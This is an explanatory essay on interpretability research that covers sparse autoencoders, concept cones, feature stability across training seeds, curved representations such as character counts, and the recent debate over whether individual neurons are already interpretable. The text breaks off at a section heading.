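In the two-neuron example, a researcher who sees only the activations has to work out three features from two numbers. This is possible only because few features are present at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) therefore proposes searching for a set of directions, a few of which add up to each activation. Researchers had studied this problem since the 1990s, calling it sparse dictionary learning, where the "dictionary" is the set of directions.

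A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a simple network that learns such a dictionary. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation x and computes a strength f for each feature i:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights for detecting the feature, cᵢ is a number that sets how easily the feature switches on, and b is an offset shared by all features. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation by adding up the feature directions dᵢ in proportion to their strengths:

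x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Training adjusts all these numbers, over a very large set of activations, to make the following quantity as small as possible:

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features and is multiplied by a weight λ that the researcher chooses. Each direction must have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

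The zebra photo produced the activation (3, 1, 4) in the earlier three-neuron classifier. Suppose an SAE has learned four directions for that layer: (0.6, 0, 0.8), (0, 1, 0), (0.8, 0, −0.6) and (0, 0.6, −0.8). For simplicity, the encoder uses these directions as its detection weights, b is zero and every cᵢ is −0.2. The zebra scores 5, 1, 0 and −2.6 along the four directions. Subtracting 0.2 from each score and applying the ReLU gives strengths of 4.8, 0.8, 0 and 0.

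The decoder multiplies the first direction by 4.8 and the second by 0.8, then adds the results to get (2.88, 0.8, 3.84). The squared error is 0.12² + 0.2² + 0.16² = 0.08. With λ = 0.4, the penalty is 0.4 × 5.6 = 2.24, and the total is 2.32. The first direction separated striped things from plain ones, and the brown horse, at (1, 5, 0), scored 5 along the second. A researcher might therefore describe the zebra as having a lot of repeated contrast and a little of something horses have, but the SAE returns only the numbers.

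The penalty makes the SAE's strengths too low, here 4.8 instead of 5. A common alternative is the top-k rule, which keeps the k highest strengths, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. With k = 2 and no subtraction, the strengths are 5 and 1 and the reconstruction is perfect. With k = 1, the reconstruction loses the horse-like part.

The penalty also explains why the SAE doesn't use the three neurons as its features. They would rebuild the zebra exactly, with strengths of 3, 1 and 4, but the penalty would be 3.2. A single feature pointing at this photo would have a strength of about 5.1 and a penalty of 2.04, lower than any of these options. But a dictionary doesn't have room for a feature for every photo, so training tends to produce directions that many photos share. A larger dictionary can hold more specific features, so the researcher's choice of size affects what the method finds.

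### Anthropic's dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues tested the method on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion of its activations, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely.

To compare features with neurons, one author rated 162 of them without knowing which were which. The rater guessed what each one represented and gave it a score of up to 14. The score combined the rater's confidence, how specific the guess was, and how well the guess fitted both the text that activated the feature or neuron and the words that the feature or neuron made more likely. The text examples covered the whole range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons seem to represent a single concept if a researcher examines only their strongest responses. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant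 that the rater could not form a guess. The difference is very large, but it comes from one person's judgment of a small sample.

One feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up only 0.13% of the model's training text, but 81% of the text fragments that activated the feature and 98% of those that activated it strongly. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. This is better evidence that the model uses the feature than the ratings are, because the SAE was trained only on activations and had no information about their effect on later computations.

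Bricken and colleagues also replaced the whole layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions. The model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provides, or 94.5% with the largest dictionary. The part that the SAE failed to reconstruct could contain many rare features, so the 79% figure doesn't mean that researchers understood 79% of the layer.

The most surprising features responded to base64, a code that writes computer data as strings of letters and digits. The dictionary with 512 features had one feature for it, while the one with 4,096 had three more specific ones, a pattern Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. One of the three responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they decoded some of the strings it responded to and found ordinary text. Nobody had thought of testing the model for that distinction,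 so a supervised concept method would have missed it, but the researchers could explain it in a sentence once they had found it.

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model at the time. *Scaling Monosemanticity* used dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features for a middle layer. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million text fragments. For a few selected features, another Claude model used a scale from 0 to 3 to rate how well samples of text matched the proposed meaning. Most of the samples that strongly activated a feature matched its proposed meaning well.

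The best-known feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photos of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its highest observed activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature can control what the model writes about, but it is weaker evidence of what the feature normally does, since the model never produces such a high activation on its own.

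Researchers have since mainly changed how SAEs enforce sparsity. Kulkarni and colleagues list newer designs, including JumpReLU, which learns a threshold below which a feature stays off, and Matryoshka SAEs, which arrange features in levels from general to specific. Researchers now also apply SAEs to image models and to models that combine images with text.

### Concept cones

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) argue in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that SAEs and concept bottleneck models learn the same kind of object, although people choose the concepts in a bottleneck model. Each method learns a list of directions and describes an input by how strongly the input expresses each direction. The strengths are never negative, because an SAE uses a ReLU and a bottleneck model gives each concept a value between 0 and 1.

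Adding up directions in non-negative amounts can produce only some activations. With two directions in a plane, the possible sums fill the wedge between them. In general, the set of possible sums for a list of directions d₁ to dₙ is called a cone:

{α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + αₙdₙ, where every αᵢ ≥ 0}

On this view, the methods differ in how they select a cone. A bottleneck model selects one that fits the annotators' labels and gives accurate answers, while an SAE selects one that rebuilds activations from few features. ACE also fits this view, because it assigns each fragment a strength of 1 for its own cluster and 0 for all others.

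Rocchi and colleagues use the shared description to compare the two kinds of model directly. They argue that a good SAE dictionary should be able to rebuild the directions of human concepts from a few of its features, though they do not expect every feature to match a human concept. They trained both kinds of model on three image networks, using 168 concepts for bird photos and 3,545 for ImageNet. As a control, they repeated the comparison with random, untrained SAEs.

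Their first measure, coverage, is the share of the concept directions' total squared length that the SAE's cone can reproduce. Across all six comparisons, the random SAEs had coverage of 65% to 91%, while the trained ones had only 1% to 25%. The two-neuron example helps explain why. Non-negative sums of its three spokes reach every point in the plane, so their cone contains every possible concept direction, whether or not the network represents that concept. Random directions also point all over the space, and Rocchi and colleagues conclude that high coverage means little by itself.

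The trained SAEs did better on the other measures. On ImageNet, a linear formula predicted 71% to 77% of the variation in the bottleneck model's concept values from the trained SAE's features, compared with 20% to 32% from the random SAE's. The difference was smaller on the birds, at 81% to 96% compared with 71% to 85%. But individual features rarely matched individual concepts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between a trained feature and its closest concepts was 0.21 to 0.35 on ImageNet and at most 0.13 on the birds. For one of the bird networks, the trained and random SAEs both scored 0.092.

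Features can together predict a human concept well even if no single feature matches it. If one feature's strength is always A + B and another's is always A + 2B, we can calculate both A and B from the two features, but neither feature stands for A or B alone. So the trained SAEs had kept much of the information about human concepts without dividing it up as people do. Some mismatch is unavoidable, since an SAE must also represent everything in a photo that isn't on the list of concepts.

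The results also depended heavily on how the researchers set up the SAE. With one network on ImageNet, raising the share of features that could be active at once from 0.12% to 1.2% increased coverage from 5% to 94%, but the predictable share of the concept values only rose from 74% to 79%. Rocchi and colleagues recommend intermediate settings, and present agreement with a bottleneck model as a check that a dictionary contains some expected structure. But they mostly used jointly trained bottleneck models as the reference, and these are prone to leakage, so a feature could disagree with the neuron for "red wing" because the neuron is impure, not the feature. This is less worrying because they report similar conclusions with other types of bottleneck model. They also accept that no list of human concepts is a complete standard.

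### Adding chosen concepts to a dictionary

Researchers can also combine the two approaches in one model. Kulkarni and colleagues did so in 2025 to fill the gaps in an SAE they had trained on an image network. They first gave each of the SAE's 65,536 features two scores. The interpretability score measured how well the feature matched a concept from Broden. To score steerability, they connected the image network to a language model, gave the network a blank white image, forced the feature to a high value and asked for a one-word description of the image. The score was higher when the answer was closer to the feature's label.

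Only 19% of the features were above average on both scores, and 36% were below average on both. Another 25% steered the answer well but had low interpretability scores. These shares depend on using the average as the cutoff, and a low interpretability score may only mean that Broden has no suitable entry.

Kulkarni and colleagues then kept the 30,000 features with the highest combined scores and added a unit for each chosen concept that was missing. They trained these units to help rebuild the activation, to match another model's estimate of whether the concept appears in an image, and to change the rebuilt activation in the right way when someone adjusts them. Across three systems, the average interpretability score rose by 32.1% and the average steerability score by 14.5%.

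Most of this improvement probably came from deleting features. In the system that Kulkarni and colleagues analysed in detail, average interpretability rose from 0.154 to 0.244, but the surviving SAE features averaged 0.238 on their own. The new units were easier to interpret (0.323) but steered the model slightly less well than the surviving features (0.231 compared with 0.263). The main benefit of the new units is that users can be sure of having the concepts they asked for.

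This design makes sense for controlling an image model. It is less suited to finding unfamiliar model concepts, because a feature that matches no human concept starts with a low score and is kept only if it steers the model well enough to compensate.

### Same cone, different features

The geometric comparison treats a bottleneck model's concept directions and an SAE's dictionary as equivalent, although they have different functions. A bottleneck model uses its directions to read concept values from an activation, and passes on only those values. An SAE's dictionary contains the directions it uses to write the activation back. Reading and writing directions can differ considerably even for a single feature. In a comment published with *Towards Monosemanticity*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replicated the 2023 work, reported a median similarity of only 0.5 between a feature's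 two directions, where 1 means identical. Some of the poor matching between features and concepts could therefore come from comparing reading directions with writing directions.

A cone also doesn't show which directions the rest of the network uses. Bricken and colleagues had to intervene on the Arabic feature to find out whether the network used it, and a direction from a bottleneck model would need the same test.

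A cone also doesn't determine which features generate it. If someone rotates the three spokes of the two-neuron example by 30 degrees, their cone is still the whole plane, although all three features have changed. An activation that needed only feature A, at a strength of 1, now needs two features with a total strength of about 1.7. An SAE's sparsity penalty would therefore favor the original spokes, but this leads to the right answer only if the network's own concepts are sparse.

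## Are the discovered features the model's own units?

Training an SAE always produces a dictionary of features, even if the network's own concepts are not sparse or do not lie along straight lines. Some researchers nevertheless hoped that the dictionary would be a complete list of what a model represents. Paulo and Belrose (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that such a list was appealing because it might let researchers check that a model will never lie. This would only work if the features were the model's own rather than products of the SAE method.

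There is good reason to count a feature as one of the model's own units if separate analyses keep finding it, the model computes with it, and it does not result from an assumption built into the tool. All three conditions are necessary because two SAEs can agree on a feature just because they share the same sparsity penalty, and a large enough change to the activations along almost any direction can alter a model's output.

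### Training the same SAE twice

An SAE's weights start as random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the seed. They then paired the features of two SAEs to maximize the average similarity between partners. Similarity was the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. A pair counted as shared if the cosine was at least 0.7 for both the reading directions and the writing directions. This threshold allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions would almost never be that close, because they are almost always nearly perpendicular.

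Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model, had 32,768 features each and shared only 42% of them. Two SAEs trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

These unshared features were harder to interpret on average, but many had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1 in an automated test. Its partner in the other dictionary responded to short groups of characters inside longer words, and the cosine between the two was 0.10. So a convincing label doesn't show that a second run would find the same feature, or even that the model has learned anything. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and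 colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which SAEs found features with plausible labels in networks whose weights were still random.

How much two dictionaries overlap also depends on the researcher's settings. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with larger dictionaries and with more features active at once, and more overlap after longer training. SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty were more stable than those with the top-k rule. Earlier studies of GPT-2, an older language model, used the ReLU design and smaller dictionaries, and found that more than 90% of features were shared. Since the overlap shrinks as dictionaries grow, Paulo and Belrose advise treating an SAE's features as one useful way to divide up activation space, rather than as the features a model truly uses.

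That advice may be too pessimistic for some features. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2, and counted how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. This rate was probably higher than in Paulo and Belrose's experiments partly because the dictionaries were smaller and a match only required similar writing directions. Few features were close to the average, since many reappeared in nearly every SAE and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

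The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation, capital letters and fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic explanations, compared with 11% for stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active less often, but removing them still had a much smaller effect on the reconstruction and the model's predictions. The stable features are therefore better candidates for model concepts, since they recur and the model's predictions depend on them. They could still reflect assumptions that all 96 SAEs shared.

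Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they occupied a similar region of activation space from one SAE to the next, so they were not just noise. The SAEs seem to have divided the same region along different directions. If so, the region is a better candidate for something the model represents than any direction in it.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

Researchers also have to choose how many features a dictionary has. When Bricken and colleagues enlarged theirs, one feature for base64 became three. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask (2025) asked whether any size gives the right list, meaning a complete list of features that do not break down into simpler ones.

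To test whether an SAE finds a complete set of features, Leask inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace features of the smaller SAE that behaved similarly. Others improved the smaller SAE when added, so they must have captured information it had missed. To test whether features can be broken down, Leask trained another SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of an existing one. Many of the directions were combinations of features from a smaller SAE. Small SAEs therefore miss information, and large ones contain features that can be broken down further. Leask suggests choosing a size that suits the task, or looking for the model's units in some other way.

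The sparsity penalty helps explain why compounds appear. Suppose a model represents "starts with L" along one direction and the meaning of "lion" along a perpendicular one, and the word "lion" has a strength of 1 on both. A dictionary with these two directions needs a total strength of 2 to rebuild the activation. A single feature pointing halfway between them needs only √2, or about 1.4, so the penalty is lower. But if the SAE uses this compound for "lion", its general feature for words starting with L stays off when the model processes "lion". Someone relying on that general feature would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the first letter.

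Researchers call this feature absorption, and Paulo and Belrose describe a similar case in earlier work. They found no evidence of it in their own SAEs, although the available test was not designed for the part of the network they studied. Where absorption occurs, the gap in the "starts with L" feature comes from the SAE, because the model in this example represents the first letter of "lion" and "lamp" in exactly the same way.

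### What the dictionary leaves out

Even a dictionary of stable, simple features may describe only part of an activation. To measure how much is missing, researchers usually run the model on the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much its prediction error, or loss, rises. They often report the result as the share of a layer's contribution that the SAE preserves, which was 79% in Bricken and colleagues' study.

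This way of reporting can make an SAE look better than it is. Suppose a model's loss rises from 3.0 to 10.0 when a layer's activations are set to zero, but only to 3.35 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces them. The SAE then recovers 95% of the difference. But deleting a layer can do so much damage that most of that 95% may be easy to recover. Reducing the loss from 3.35 to 3.0 may have taken most of the model's training.

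Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, therefore expressed the damage in terms of the computing power used in training. Inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model typically made it predict about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying how features in different layers interact requires several SAEs at once, which could increase the damage. The estimate is rough, and Neel Nanda, who agreed with the main point in a reply, noted that converting a loss into computing power is difficult. SAEs have also improved since 2024.

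The part that a dictionary misses matters most to someone looking for unfamiliar concepts, because a dictionary can score well without features that are rarely active. Leaving out a hidden skill that the model uses once in a million documents would hardly affect the average loss.

### Information on a curve

SAEs describe an activation as a sum of directions, each with its own strength. This works well for something like repeated contrast, which can be weak or strong. It works less well for the months of the year, because they form a cycle, with January following December.

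A network could place the twelve months around a circle, each 30 degrees after the last. A dictionary could then represent them all with three directions, for January, May and September, which are 120 degrees apart like the spokes in the earlier two-neuron layer. Adding the January and May directions gives exactly the point for March, and other combinations of neighbouring directions give the remaining months. But a dictionary with directions for March, July and November would work equally well, with the same total sparsity penalty over the twelve months, so training could end with either. Each direction in one dictionary is 60 degrees from the nearest direction in the other, a cosine of 0.5. By Paulo and Belrose's standard, the two dictionaries would share no features, although they describe the same circle.

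Curved representations could therefore cause some of the disagreement between seeds. Paulo and Belrose suggest this themselves, and it would fit the finding that unstable features occupy similar regions. If so, the circle would be the model's unit, and the three directions would only be a way of describing positions on it.

The best-studied example is a model that counts characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with no direct measure of line length. It has to track the number of characters in the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and work out whether the next word will fit. On text wrapped at widths from 15 to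 150 characters, it predicted the breaks correctly by the third line.

When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the 150 points formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. A linear probe on the model's early activations still explained 98.5% of the variation in the count, so the probe result alone could have wrongly suggested that the model stores the count along one straight direction. The curve is a compromise between a single direction, which would place neighbouring counts too close together to tell apart reliably, and a separate direction for every count, which would take up too much space.

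The researchers also had a dictionary of 10 million features from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE. Ten of these features followed the character count. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, for example, and another between about 45 and 65. Two or three were active at a time, and their relative strengths showed the model's position on the curve. Gurnee and colleagues say that the features tile the curve, and a reconstruction from just these ten came close to all 150 average points. The researchers found similar features in dictionaries of other sizes, so the tool's settings mattered less here than they would for the circle of months.

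Interventions confirmed that the model uses the character count. Removing the curve's six dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. In one prompt, where the current line was 42 characters long, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activation's component in those dimensions with the average for a different count, and this changed whether the model broke the line.

The model also seems to compute with the curve as a whole. It has a second curve for the width of the line. Some attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other when only a certain number of characters remain. Described in terms of features, the same computation becomes many separate interactions between features for the current count and features for the width. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra detail a "complexity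 tax". Both descriptions give the same account of what the model does, but the geometric one is simpler and closer to how the calculation works.

Gurnee and colleagues still needed the features to find the geometric description. They report in a footnote that they first tried probes and interventions without looking at the features, and made little progress. They later realised they had been training probes for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. The dictionary's features helped them work out what to look for, even if those features were not the best final description.

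Finding the curve was also easier because people know what a character count is. The researchers could plot each feature's average strength against the count and pick out the ten that varied with it. With an unfamiliar quantity, they would not know what to plot the features against, and might never notice that ten scattered features were related.

Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, gives a severe example of this problem in *The World Inside Neural Networks*. It used an unsupervised method to find a group of points in a language model arranged by how well words rhyme with "-ore". "Door" is near one end, "car" is further along and "wire" is near the other end. An SAE needed 23 features to reconstruct this structure, with labels that included "Words beginning with 'Hor'", terms for statistical correlation, and names for the parties in a legal case. It would be hard to guess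 from these labels that the features had anything to do with rhyme. Goodfire says that SAEs tend to "shatter" such structures but that researchers can reassemble them from the features, and promises to explain how in a later article.

A feature's shape also affects interventions on it. Goodfire trained a small network to predict images of a car driving on a hilly track, and found that the network represented the car's positions along a curve. Moving the activation along the curve moved the car smoothly up and down the hill. Moving it in a straight line between two points on the curve garbled the images or made the car jump elsewhere. If an intervention on a straight feature breaks a model's output, the feature may be wrong, or the researcher may have pushed the activation off a curve.

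### The neuron for cats and cars

SAEs became popular because researchers thought that neurons were poor units. The most famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Bricken and colleagues cited it in 2023 when they argued for using SAE features instead. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, who helped establish the original interpretation and now works at Goodfire, argued that he and others had misread the neuron. His working hypothesis is that most neurons already make sense, so researchers can study a network directly without training a second one to take it apart.

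Under the new interpretation, the neuron detects a V shape shared by cat faces and car fronts, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. The Chinese news report *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026) adds that the neuron also responds to foxes' pointed faces, flames and fireboat spray, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

The same report attributes the mistake to older tools. Researchers used to study a neuron by having an algorithm generate the image that activated it most strongly. The training photos contained so many animals that fur and whiskers appeared in these images whatever the neuron detected. Cammarata's group kept the generated images closer to real ones and also looked at what suppressed each neuron.

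Unlike the cat-and-car reading, the V-shape reading predicts that the neuron will respond to flames but not to a cat with no visible V shape. The reported responses to flames and water jets support the V-shape reading. A stronger test would use plain drawings of V shapes, along with photographs of cats and cars taken from angles that hide the shape.

A second classic example, also involving cars, is a circuit in InceptionV1 that Chris Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described in 2020. Information about cars seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons, which they took as a sign of superposition, in which the network stores a feature among unrelated neurons and later recovers it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads the combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. According to 高, the dog neurons actually detect objects that face the camera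 and look symmetrical, which could be dogs or cars.

Cammarata accepts that InceptionV1's last layers are messy, but attributes this to flaws in its design. In newer designs with the same training data and number of parameters, he found that 99–100% of neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. The smaller ones had broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several, rather than packing unrelated things together as superposition would predict.

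This seriously challenges the standard account, but there is also evidence against treating neurons as the model's own units in older image networks. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the network's early layers, which researchers had considered relatively clean. The SAEs revealed detectors for curved edges that were not apparent from single neurons, and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to interpret. Bau and colleagues had found that AlexNet's neurons were more recognisable than random directions, so neurons can improve on those without being the best units available.

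One can also reject superposition without accepting neurons as units. The post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that researchers observe polysemantic neurons, and that superposition is only one explanation for them. For example, a layer with two neurons could store just two features, along the perpendicular directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron would then respond to both features, even though the layer has enough dimensions to represent them separately.

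### Neurons in language models

Each layer of a modern language model has at least one block of neurons called an MLP. The MLP reads from the residual stream, a running activation that all the layers share, and adds its result back to it. Each neuron applies its nonlinear function separately, so rotating the neurons' axes before this step would change what the network computes. This gives neurons a special status that directions in the residual stream lack. Two researchers who study the same model will also always find the same neurons, whatever random seed they use, though they can still disagree about whether each neuron stands for one thing.

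In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that both sides may be partly right. The residual stream has to carry information for every layer, so it needs to be compressed and probably uses superposition. Superposition in the neurons would create too much interference, and correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. On this view, SAEs could be useful for the residual stream even if they are unnecessary for neurons. Curved representations like the character count were also found in the residual stream, so neurons without superposition would not rule them out.

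In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts a neuron's strong positive and strong negative outputs separately, calling each a pole. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

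The percentages depend heavily on how weak an output can be and still count, as Cammarata says. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic, but it also responds weakly to other voyages and to the steam engines of the period. This makes the comparison with earlier results less clear, because Bricken and colleagues' rater, who gave the median neuron a score of 0, judged neurons on their whole range of outputs.

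Cammarata's colleagues therefore tested whether the weak outputs matter. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many specialised blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of outputs in these blocks to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. There were exceptions, such as a neuron mainly for Colorado that has a rare second role involving tornadoes.

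AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested how useful the descriptions were. Given only a neuron's description, a model distinguished passages that the neuron responded to from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because a description like "legal documents" would do well even if the neuron responded only to the names of plaintiffs.

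Simulation is a harder test of a neuron's description. Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced the neuron's strong outputs with values that another model had guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the procedure could have repaired. Agents could also use a description to write text that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results are good evidence that the descriptions capture much of what strong outputs do. But Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are truly polysemantic, meaning that they have more than one meaning.

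Researchers outside Goodfire have reached similar conclusions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse an account of how a model produces an answer as SAE features do. This undermines one of the main reasons for using SAEs, which was that explanations in terms of neurons would involve far too many parts.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute instead of what activates them. A neuron always adds the same vector, a list of numbers, to the residual stream, scaled by its current output. It can add more or less of this vector, or subtract it, but it cannot add something different for cats than for cars. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to translate these vectors into words and checked whether a neuron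 was adding two unrelated concepts at once. They found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

In Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, one neuron is active both for a question about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and for a question about the author of a Gospel (John). In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description of the text that activates the neuron did not mention the name.

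Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's vector keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. But to make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, though most of these represented something related to the fact. A single neuron can therefore be easy to interpret without being the unit in which the model stores a piece of knowledge.

### How much this explains

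Researchers immediately argued over Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts, a Stanford researcher, considered it little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier, according to *Media Monitor*'s summary of the MIT Technology Review article. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall outlook much. Cammarata said that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

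The article appeared on 19 October, before either Tigges and colleagues or Shone and Dunlap published their results. Potts's criticism is weaker now that measurements support part of the hunch. Hilton's still applies, because a short description of every neuron would be like a dictionary of a foreign language, which helps a translator a great deal but can't be used on its own to learn what a particular book is about.

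*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%, the same increase as in Tigges and colleagues' earlier experiment. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. An explanation of how the largest model produces one token could therefore involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each has a single clear role.

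The model that Tigges and colleagues studied may also be an unusually favourable case. They left untouched the one block that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included this block and ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them, compared with the original 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked very selective mainly because the model had already sorted the tokens before they reached the neurons. Grouping tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai had not yet repeated this test on Tigges and colleagues' model, where the sorting depends less on the token's identity.

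Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their outputs are in the top or bottom 3% of their range, which is also where the descriptions work best. If the Gemma models need between a fifth and two fifths of their neurons for each token, some of the outputs they depend on are probably between these extremes. The percentages measure slightly different things, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that the descriptions may cover less of an ordinary model than of the one in the study.

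testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different problem: descriptions that predict a neuron's behaviour on ordinary text may fail on unusual text. The post suggests trying gibberish, prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Unusual inputs are where models are most likely to do something unexpected, so these tests would be more informative than further examples of everyday text.

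Goodfire has a financial interest in the answer, because customers have more reason to buy interpretability tools if models are easy to understand. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* also reports that OpenAI has discussed acquiring Goodfire or working with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's financial interest is a reason to give extra weight to the studies by Arora and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap, who do not work for the company.

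### One concept or two?

Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on which inputs people regard as unrelated. It can stop counting as polysemantic when somebody notices a connection between those inputs, even if the network hasn't changed. Tigges and colleagues make the same point, so they classify neurons by their role in the computation before asking whether the texts that activate them have similar meanings.

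*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five standards that researchers use to decide whether a unit has a single meaning: the inputs that activate it form a coherent group, it reliably detects a particular concept, it has a short description, it has a single causal role, or it can't be split into smaller parts. A unit can meet one standard and fail another. The "John" neuron has a single causal role, because it always promotes the same name, but the inputs that activate it include password crackers and Gospels, which don't form a coherent group. Many SAE features have short descriptions but split into smaller parts in a meta-SAE.

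Cammarata thinks some neurons still look polysemantic because neurons grow by "recursive generalization", adding related cases to the concept they already detect. One neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic.

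A patient interpreter can connect almost any two things in a few steps. Cammarata has better evidence than that, because he watched neurons during training and saw their responses spread to similar inputs. It would still help to test, as a control, whether the same researchers or AI agents could find equally convincing connections between inputs taken from two randomly chosen neurons. If they could, the connections they find between a single neuron's inputs would mean very little.

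A single description also has to predict more than a list does. "Cats and cars" and "V shapes" fit the original photos equally well, but they make different predictions for flames and round-faced cats, which can be tested. No experiment can decide whether "John" is one concept. The neuron can be treated as a single unit for predicting the model's next word, but as a detector of questions about hacking, it would also respond to Bible study.

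## Does naming what is found bring human vocabulary back?

A sparse autoencoder returns directions without names, which researchers then label in ordinary language. A concept that people lack could get lost at this step, even if the algorithm had found it.

### Predicting a neuron from its description

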